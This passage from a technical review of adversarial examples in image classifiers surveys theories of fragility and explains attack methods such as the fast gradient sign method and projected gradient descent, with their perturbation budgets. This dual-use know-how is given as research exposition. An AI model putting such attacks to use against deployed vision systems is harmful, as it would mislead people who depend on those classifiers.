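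Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved a general version for linear regression. The standard risk $\mathcal R^{\text{std}}$ is the average squared error against the noise-free answer. The adversarial risk $\mathcal R^{\text{adv}}_\alpha$ is the same average after an attacker has made the worst change with an L2 norm of at most $\alpha$. For estimated weights $\hat\theta$, they show that

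$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb E\|\hat\theta\|^2 + \mathcal R^{\text{std}} \;\le\; \mathcal R^{\text{adv}}_\alpha \;\le\; 2\left(\alpha^2\,\mathbb E\|\hat\theta\|^2 + \mathcal R^{\text{std}}\right)$$

A model is robust only if its weight vector is short as well as accurate. Under the standard conditions for benign overfitting, and with enough label noise, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data perfectly has a standard risk that goes to zero as the sample grows, but its length goes to infinity. So does its adversarial risk, for any fixed perturbation size. A penalty on large weights shortens the vector, but under some further conditions it cannot keep both risks low. Hao and Zhang extend the main result to two-layer networks so wide that training barely moves their weights, which makes them behave almost like linear models.

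The effect disappears without label noise. In our example, the faint weights would have a combined length of about 0.1 instead of 10. The effect also depends on the training method. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes proofs that linear classifiers and two-layer networks trained on attacked inputs can fit noisy data and remain nearly optimal under moderate attacks. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that theorems about benign overfitting in networks mostly assume far more input dimensions than examples. CIFAR-10 has far fewer dimensions than examples, with 3,072 values per image and 50,000 images.

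Peng and Yang (2026) claim in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that no method that closely fits noisy labels can be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. An attacker can move an input to a training point within reach, where the model has to return that point's noisy label. If the attacker can move the input by $r$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, closely fitting $n$ training points adds an error of order $n r^d$. This is roughly the number of training points within reach, so more data increases this added error. In one of their simulations, with a single input variable and 80 examples, a smooth fit had an error of 0.072 and an exact fit had 0.093. When the attacker could move the input by 0.05, the errors rose to 0.158 for the smooth fit and 0.827 for the exact fit.

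Their conclusion that networks which fit their training data perfectly cannot be robust goes too far for photographs. Suppose images varied in only 40 independent ways, each spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 50,000 images, $n r^d$ would not reach 1 until $r$ was about 0.76, whereas the ostrich pictures changed by less than 0.01 on average. An imperceptible change almost never reaches another training image. Memorised noise can matter for photographs only if it affects the network's answers far from the mislabelled image, as it does in the linear example, or if the images form tight clusters.

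In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) analysed data that falls into clusters. If a classifier fits one mislabelled training example in a cluster, an attacker who can alter inputs enough to cross the cluster can make the classifier fail on everything in it. With 100 equally likely clusters and 1 percent of the labels wrong, about 76,000 training examples are enough, by their formula, to put a wrong label in every cluster with 95 percent confidence. The classifier could still be right on almost every new input that hasn't been altered.

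Sanyal's group then gave random labels to 15 percent of the MNIST training digits. Ordinary training fitted all of these labels. Adversarial training, which perturbs the inputs at each step to make them as hard as possible for the current network, left 997 errors on the training set, 994 of them on digits with random labels. It still fitted most of the roughly 9,000 random labels. In a related experiment, adding label noise raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary test error. The group also found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 data, so the mechanism is realistic. But they say that label noise is not the only cause, and that classifiers in practice are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them.

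### Robustness can take more data

Even a model trained on clean labels can be too imprecise an estimate to withstand an attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed this with two classes of inputs that have $d$ features each. The average input of one class is a vector $\theta$ with entries of typical size 1, and the average of the other is $-\theta$. Each feature of every input has independent noise with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, a single feature is weak evidence of the class, but all the features together identify it.

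One labelled example is enough to classify 99 percent of new inputs correctly. We simply use the example, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, which averages out over the features of a new input. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift each feature to match the sign of its weight, and then the noise adds up instead. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt n$. To withstand the attack, we need on the order of

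$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples, up to constants and a logarithm, once $\varepsilon$ is large enough to matter. For a fixed budget, the requirement grows with $\sqrt d$, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image 224 pixels square. No learning algorithm can do substantially better, so removing parameters would not help.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its perturbed training images fully but classified only 47 percent of perturbed test images correctly, against 87 percent of unaltered ones. Judged by its accuracy on perturbed images, the network has overfitted its sample. This gap is the best support for the idea that fragility comes from a poor parameter estimate, because it results from having too few examples and shrinks with more examples from the same distribution. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal it.

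The extra data is not always necessary. If every pixel is pure black or pure white, rounding the pixels removes any small perturbation before it reaches the classifier, and a single example is enough again. On MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a robust network needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Smooth fits can take more parameters

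The overfitting explanation recommends fewer parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that points the other way. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the most that a function's output can change per unit of L2 change in its input. Take $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and a model with $p$ parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise, and suppose that the average squared training error is lower than $\sigma^2$ by an amount $\gamma$, so that the model has fitted some of the noise. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

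$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof assumes that the data distribution satisfies isoperimetry, as many high-dimensional distributions do, meaning that a smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. The probability that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches varied random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$ for one example and $e^{-nd/L^2}$ for all $n$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit all the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law, which says that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

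For a model with one parameter per CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{nd/p} = \sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. For the small Inception network it is about 10, and reaching 1 would take 154 million parameters. These figures treat every pixel value as a separate dimension, although real images vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke allow for this when they compare the law with an earlier experiment on MNIST. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they predict that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at around three million. They call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because the experiment measured robust accuracy and used a different norm.

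The law gives a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, but a large model's constant may be higher. The law is therefore compatible with the theorem of Hao and Zhang, which they present as disproving the idea that extra parameters bring robustness. A linear model has one parameter per input value, so $p = d$ and the square root reduces to $\sqrt n$ however many features we add. With 100 examples, that is 10, which is the length of the weights in our example.

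Later papers derive related results under different conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers arbitrary distributions but obtains a weaker bound of $\sqrt{n/p}$, so about $n$ parameters might be enough to fit some data smoothly. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the requirement of roughly $nd$ parameters to classifiers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the original limit on weight size for one common type of two-layer network, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) adds experimental support, reporting that sensitivity to input changes peaks at the interpolation threshold and falls as networks grow beyond it. An excess of parameters is therefore a poor explanation for fragility.

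### What the loss leaves out

Shalizi noted that each training image has big gaps around it, so training to do well on these images "doesn't care about small-scale continuity", meaning whether the output stays the same when the pixels change slightly. In his view, the network does what its designers built it to do. More images would narrow the gaps without changing the objective. Even with unlimited data, errors in the improbable pockets that Szegedy's group proposed would add almost nothing to the loss.

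The claim about the training distribution therefore holds most generally. It applies to a small linear classifier as much as to a large network, and it is consistent with a perfect test score. The claim about the sample is true in a narrower sense, because memorised noise and imprecise estimates can make a model fragile while its clean accuracy stays high. The claim about the benchmark explains very little of the fragility.

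Still, a loss that doesn't account for small changes to the input allows adversarial examples but doesn't guarantee them. The straight line through the tank readings also came from a loss measured only at the readings, yet the line was smooth between them. We need a further explanation for why the 2013 search found a misclassified image close to every photograph it tried.

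## How can changes too small to see add up to a wrong answer?

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are fragile to adversarial examples because they are too linear, and rejected the idea that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. A linear function of many inputs can turn many tiny changes into one large change in its output.

### Adding up small changes

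Suppose that a linear classifier has weights $w_i$ and that an attacker may change each pixel value $x_i$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The score of the altered image is

$$\sum_i w_i (x_i + \delta_i) = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

The attacker controls only the last sum. Each of its terms is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The best attack is therefore $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and it raises the score by

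$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift in the score grows with $n$, even though the limit on how much each pixel value can change stays the same.

A colour image 224 pixels square has $n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. Suppose all the weights have the same size $m$ and differ only in sign. If the attacker changes every value by one brightness level out of 255, the score moves by $150{,}528\,m/255$, or about $590m$. To get the same shift by changing as few values as possible, the attacker would have to switch about 590 of them between fully dark and fully bright.

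Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by one level. Most of the terms cancel, because a sum of $n$ terms with random signs is typically about $\sqrt n$ times the size of one term. The score moves by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt n$, or $1.5m$, which is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times less than before, even though the two changes are the same size in both the L-infinity and L2 norms. To match the attack, random changes would have to move each value by about 388 levels, which is more than the whole range from dark to bright. This explains why Szegedy's group found that random noise did so little damage.

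Goodfellow's group compared the effect to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message inside something else, such as a picture. A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the visible content of the photograph is a far stronger signal than the perturbation.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear as a whole, but its designers build it from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. If the network behaves almost linearly close to an image $x$ with label $y$, its loss $J$ there is approximately

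$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}$$

This has the same form as the linear score, with the slopes of the loss in place of the weights. The change that raises the loss most within the budget is therefore

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. Back-propagation computes all the slopes in one pass, whereas the 2013 attack had to run an optimiser many times for each image. On the three-pixel cat from earlier, the method brightens the first pixel, leaves the second unchanged and darkens the third. This is the same change that reached the decision boundary at 0.35.

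The method's best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet classified the original correctly with 57.7 percent confidence, but classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence (picture and figures reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists). Here $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, about one brightness level on the scale of the network's inputs. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that a standard 8-bit image file cannot store a change that small. The attack therefore altered the numbers that GoogLeNet received, and an attacker who could only supply an ordinary image file would need a slightly larger change.

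The clearest test of the linear argument used a classifier with no hidden layers to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6 percent of the original digits. Changing the pixels with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the range from black to white, raised its error rate to 99 percent. For a linear classifier with two classes, the method gives exactly the most damaging change that the budget allows. This change is easy to see, since it is about four times the typical per-pixel change in the 2013 attack on digits. People can still read the altered digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or background.

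Perturbations of the same size raised the error of a deeper digit network to 89.4 percent, and its average confidence in the wrong labels was 97.6 percent. When Goodfellow's group moved a digit further in the attack direction by increasing $\varepsilon$, the network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples occupy small, scattered regions.

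The linear account could also explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a change that matches the signs of one network's weights will match many of another's. The researchers made adversarial digits for the deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. The same comparison with a much less linear network, which responds only to inputs near a learned centre, gave 54.3 percent. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

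Attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, succeed more often than attacks that take a single step. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) treat this as evidence against the linear account. In a perfectly linear model, the gradient would have the same direction everywhere, so the extra steps would add nothing. The success of single-step attacks shows that networks are linear enough for the argument to work, but attackers can also exploit their curvature.

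### Are larger images easier to attack?

The formula $\varepsilon m n$ suggests that fragility grows with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the score of the unaltered image grows too. Doubling the number of pixels, while keeping the same distributions of pixel values and weights, doubles both that score and the attacker's shift. Their ratio, which determines whether the label changes, stays the same.

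To test whether more pixels make a classifier easier to fool, one experiment enlarged images of threes and sevens from 28 to 200 pixels square, filling in the new pixels by interpolation. A linear classifier misclassified 2.7 percent of the images at either size. Making it misclassify 99 percent took a change with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel of 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, so having fifty times as many pixels barely affected how much each pixel had to change.

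The interpolated pixels mostly repeat what their neighbours already show, so the evidence for the correct label grows as fast as the attacker's shift. But if the signs of the weights were unrelated to the image, the terms of the ordinary score would largely cancel, and the score would grow only with $\sqrt n$, while the attacker's shift would still grow with $n$.

A network's random starting weights fit this second case. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures, the sum of the absolute slopes grows as $\sqrt n$ before training. In a single layer, this happens because designers usually give the starting weights a typical size of about $1/\sqrt n$ to keep the outputs from growing with the number of inputs. Substituting $m = 1/\sqrt n$ into $\varepsilon m n$ gives a shift of $\varepsilon \sqrt n$. For the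 224-pixel image and a change of one brightness level, the shift is 1.5, while the ordinary score is typically below 1.

Image size therefore matters for random weights but not for Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits. Where a trained network falls between these cases depends on how much independent evidence the extra pixels carry and how the network has learned to use it.

### How layers multiply a change

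In a deep network, each layer can enlarge the change that it receives from the layer before. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit $L_k$ on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, the most that the layer can multiply the L2 length of a change. For a layer of weighted sums, this limit is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, meaning the most that the matrix stretches any input. A ReLU never lengthens a change, and neither does max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The limits therefore multiply:

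$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K \,\|\delta\|_2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's list of class scores. AlexNet's five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, have limits of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. Its three final layers have limits of 3.12, 4 and 4. Each limit is small, but their product is about 793,000, even without AlexNet's normalisation layers.

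This does not prove that AlexNet is fragile, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. For example, suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a limit of 10, so the product of the limits is 100, but the two layers together leave every change as it was.

A small product, however, would prove that a network is robust. If the highest score exceeds every other score by $g$ and the limits multiply to $L$, no change with an L2 norm below $g/(\sqrt 2 L)$ can alter the label. With $g = 10$ and $L = 793{,}000$, this guarantee covers only changes smaller than about 0.000009, far less than one brightness level in one pixel. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the limits about AlexNet's behaviour under a realistic attack. Szegedy's group made the same distinction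 and suggested penalising large limits during training.

To prove fragility, one has to show that some change really does get through all the layers. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, did this for convolutional networks with random weights. Their networks choose between two classes according to whether the output is positive or negative. The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

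1. The output for the given input is no larger than some constant $a$, whether positive or negative.
2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input has a length of at least some constant $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from the input, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient is therefore at least $2C/3$ long throughout this neighbourhood. Following it uphill or downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least $4a/3$, more than enough to reverse its sign. A more technical version of the argument shows that a single gradient step reverses the sign with probability at least 95 percent.

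The length of this step does not grow with the number of input values $n$, while the length of a typical input grows as $\sqrt n$, so the change relative to the input is of order $1/\sqrt n$. For $n = 150{,}528$, that is about a quarter of one percent, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture and that the theorem does not specify. No attack on a typical random network could succeed with a much smaller change.

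The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much the width may grow from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar methods to work for ReLU networks. A bigger restriction is that "most" refers to networks with random weights, while the networks people use to classify photographs are trained. Training could reduce or increase the sensitivity. But overfitting cannot have created it, since it is there before a network has seen any data.

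### Boundaries tilted toward the data

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with many inputs and no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 pixels square, with random noise in its left half. The right half was entirely black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gave almost no weight to the noise and equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. A linear model with 10,000 inputs is therefore not necessarily fragile, contrary to what Goodfellow's group had written.

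They also questioned whether the altered threes and sevens show the same phenomenon as the altered panda. The change to the digits is visible and looks roughly like an average seven minus an average three, or the reverse, while the change to the panda looks like fine-grained noise.

One explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose that every example has two features. The first, $x_1$, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second, $x_2$, is always within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1$ labels every example correctly, and so does one that uses the sign of $x_1 + 100x_2$, because the second term is at most 0.1 in size. But examples are 1 away from the first classifier's boundary and only about 0.01 away from the second's. The second boundary is tilted so that it runs close to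 the data, but both classifiers have the same test accuracy.

The boundary can tilt steeply with little effect on accuracy. If the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in another, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 percent of inputs. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on perturbed images works by removing such tilts.

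Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting causes the tilting. When they replaced 5 percent of the black-and-white training images with pure noise, a classifier with no limit on its weights separated even the noise images correctly by tilting almost as far as possible. The changes that then fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as in the panda picture. A suitable penalty on large weights prevented this.

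Another of their experiments, however, produced an extreme tilt without overfitting. They rescaled the handwritten digits so that every direction had the same variance, a common preparation step called whitening, and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. The classifier had a test error of 1.5 percent on new digits, slightly better than they had achieved with the raw pixels, yet a change of around $10^{-18}$ was enough to alter the label it gave. This is an unusually bad case, because the whitening had magnified rounding errors in directions where the digits do not vary at all.

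Tilting explains how a boundary can come very close to every image without lowering the test score. It does not show why training would produce such a boundary in a deep network, or whether the low-variance directions contain patterns that help predict the label.

### Rare errors on high-dimensional spheres

The adversarial examples described so far are inputs that the training distribution hardly ever produces. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found them among ordinary inputs too. They invented a task in which a network must classify points by which of two 500-dimensional spheres they lie on. The spheres have the same centre, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. Because the researchers know the exact distribution, they can require an attack to keep each point on its original sphere, so the altered point is still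 a legitimate input with the same correct label.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, made no errors on 20 million new points. An attack that searched the spheres for errors still found some. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

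Rare errors can be close to almost every point because of how area is distributed on a high-dimensional sphere. On a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, a random point is typically only about $1/\sqrt n$ from the equator, so almost all of the surface lies near the equator. This is true whichever direction is chosen as north.

Suppose now that a classifier misclassifies 1 percent of the inner sphere. A known geometric theorem establishes that the errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1 percent of the area stays close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, it has to extend down to a height of about 0.10 to include that much area, and most points are then about 0.10 away from it. In general, if $\mu$ is the error rate, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error is at most approximately

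$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. This limit applies to any classifier, however it works. To double the distance from 0.10, the error rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. At one error in ten million, the limit is still only 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and the measured distances were all close to the limit for their error rates. On these spheres, a classifier can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

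A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes, and it classifies everything correctly only if every axis ends between the two spheres. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new points, but most of its axes had the wrong length (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). A random point has a small component along every axis, so the errors from axes that are too long and axes that are too short cancel out, but an attacker can move the point toward a single bad axis. After training on 50 million points, all the axes had the right length.

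The researchers also started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further. Training measured only the average loss, which fell on new points, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay about adversarial examples, notes that a person would not need a million points to notice that every one has a length of exactly 1 or 1.3.

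The same geometry probably does not explain why classifiers of photographs are fragile. A sphere varies equally in all directions, while images vary mostly in a few. Gilmer's group described a hypothetical classifier that gets 1 percent of handwritten digits wrong, with an average L2 distance of 6.59 to the nearest error. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits does not force the network to be as fragile as it is. When the group instead placed the hypothetical errors along a direction in which digits hardly vary, as in Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, only 0.01 percent of digits were errors, but the average distance fell to 0.084. Zhao likewise judges that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

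### Class regions that almost fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues look at the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images to which it gives that class with high confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

$D$ is the number of pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient ascent until the network's confidence in the class exceeds 90 percent. They repeat this a million times and measure the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways.

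The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances along the collection's principal directions, it equals

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This measure is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and $D$ if the variation is equal in all $D$ directions. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension increases. It underestimates high dimensions, so its values for networks are lower limits.

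| Collection of CIFAR-10-sized images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images a standard network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The paper's main comparison, 3,060 against 20, mixes the two measures, but the gap is very large on either one. The standard network classified 94.78 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was zero. At ImageNet's resolution, a standard network's participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, gave about the same dimension for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

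Salvatore's group argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every image. Their simplified model treats the region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The squared difference between a random image and that centre averages $1/6$ in each of the $D$ directions. The ellipsoid extends in only $d$ of these directions, so the other $D-d$ contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the squared distance from the image to the region. For $d = 10$ this is about 510, which gives a distance of about 23. In their simulation of a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the squared distance falls to about 50, which gives a distance of about 7.

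That distance is still far larger than the usual attack budget on CIFAR-10, which is 8 brightness levels per value, or an L2 distance of at most 1.7. The model also depends on the ellipsoid's size. A tiny ball, for example, has all 3,072 dimensions but is far from almost every image. In real networks, the measured squared distance is about 600 for the regions with the lowest dimension and falls towards zero for those with the highest.

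The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The regions of more robust networks tended to have lower dimension and to be farther from random images. They found the same pattern on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, a few regions had participation ratios of around 80 to 140, and samples from these were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Almost all the other samples looked like noise.

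This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because every sample starts as random noise. A slight adjustment makes a fragile network confident, so the finished sample is still almost pure noise. Noise varies equally in all directions, so its measured dimension is close to the maximum. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about $D/(1 + D/1{,}000{,}000)$, which is 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's. These are almost exactly the figures for the standard networks. A robust network requires much larger adjustments, which replace more of the noise and lower the measured dimension. The method would therefore produce some correlation between dimension and robustness even if dimension had no influence on fragility.

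The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The figure for real images comes from photographs in a dataset, but the figure for networks includes any input the network accepts. A fair comparison would include every image a person would confidently call a cat, such as drawings and noisy photographs, and nobody has sampled that set.

The results establish that every class has noise-like images that a standard network confidently assigns to it, and that such images lie very near almost any starting point, but not that high dimension causes the fragility. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43 percent although its participation ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, so a network can become considerably more robust while the dimension stays high. Most of the robust networks were also trained on perturbed images, which may have changed robustness and dimension independently.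 A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional regions, without showing them perturbed images, and then measure whether they withstand attacks better.

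## Do networks rely on real patterns that people ignore?

A tilted decision boundary passes close to every photograph along directions in which photographs hardly vary. Those directions might be irrelevant to the label, or they might contain faint patterns that help predict it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary datasets contain such patterns. On their account, networks learn these patterns because doing so improves accuracy, and an attacker fools a network by altering the patterns.

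### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes and write the label $y$ as +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training distribution. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb E\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst change that an attacker can make to each image. With $\Delta$ as the set of allowed changes, this means that for some $\gamma > 0$

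$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when $\gamma = 0$, so an attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

Suppose every cat photograph contained a faint checkerboard, with alternate pixels one brightness level lighter and one darker, and every dog photograph contained the reverse pattern. A feature that is +1 for the cat pattern and −1 for the dog pattern has a usefulness of 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by two levels can turn either pattern into the other, which reduces the feature's usefulness to −1. Suppose a second feature, based on the shape of the ears, gives the right sign for 90 percent of photographs. Its usefulness is 0.8, and if the same attacker can shift that by at most 0.1, it stays at 0.7 or above. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy,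 so it favours the checkerboard.

### Training on the wrong labels

Nobody can list the non-robust features of real photographs, so Ilyas's group tested for them indirectly. The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and had six steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on the ordinary training images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so every bird gets the target "cat" and every deer gets the target "dog".
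3. Alter each image slightly so that the network gives it the target label. The attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps that raise the target's probability and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget.
4. Store the altered image with the target as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

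The researchers limited the change to each image to an L2 norm of 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel value, so the altered bird still looks like a bird. They repeated the experiment on photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
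| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Every label in the next-class version looks wrong to a person. A network that learned what a person sees in those images would call an ordinary bird a cat and score close to zero. The new network, trained only on these images, instead got 43.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images right, when guessing would give 10 percent.

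In this training set, only the small alterations connect the label "cat" with cats. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned those quirks, which would not have helped it classify unaltered photographs. The alterations must therefore include patterns that also occur in ordinary cat photographs. These patterns predict the labels of new images, which is strong evidence that overfitting to a sample does not explain such attacks.

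This view also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Two networks trained on different samples from the same distribution tend to learn the same predictive patterns, so a change to those patterns affects both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the next-class images. The designs that then classified ordinary test images most accurately were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. This fits the prediction, though five designs is a small sample.

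A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, the researchers adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The new images therefore contained mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on them gave 85.4 percent clean accuracy and 21.9 percent robust accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. On the original images, ordinary training gave zero robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 70.9 percent. Changing only the data therefore produced some robustness, but much less than adversarial training did.

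### Replies and rival readings

The online journal *Distill* published several responses. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the debate, even researchers who were initially sceptical replicated and extended the result, though they disagreed about what it means.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random targets. What a person sees in those images is unrelated to the label, so even a faint trace of a robust feature in the alteration helps predict the label. A linear classifier restricted to ten features that Goh could prove robust reached 23.5 percent accuracy after training on those images. Trained on the next-class images, it reached 6.8 percent, worse than guessing, because the robust features in those images point to the wrong class. The 43.7 percent from the next-class images is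 therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3 percent from the random-target images.

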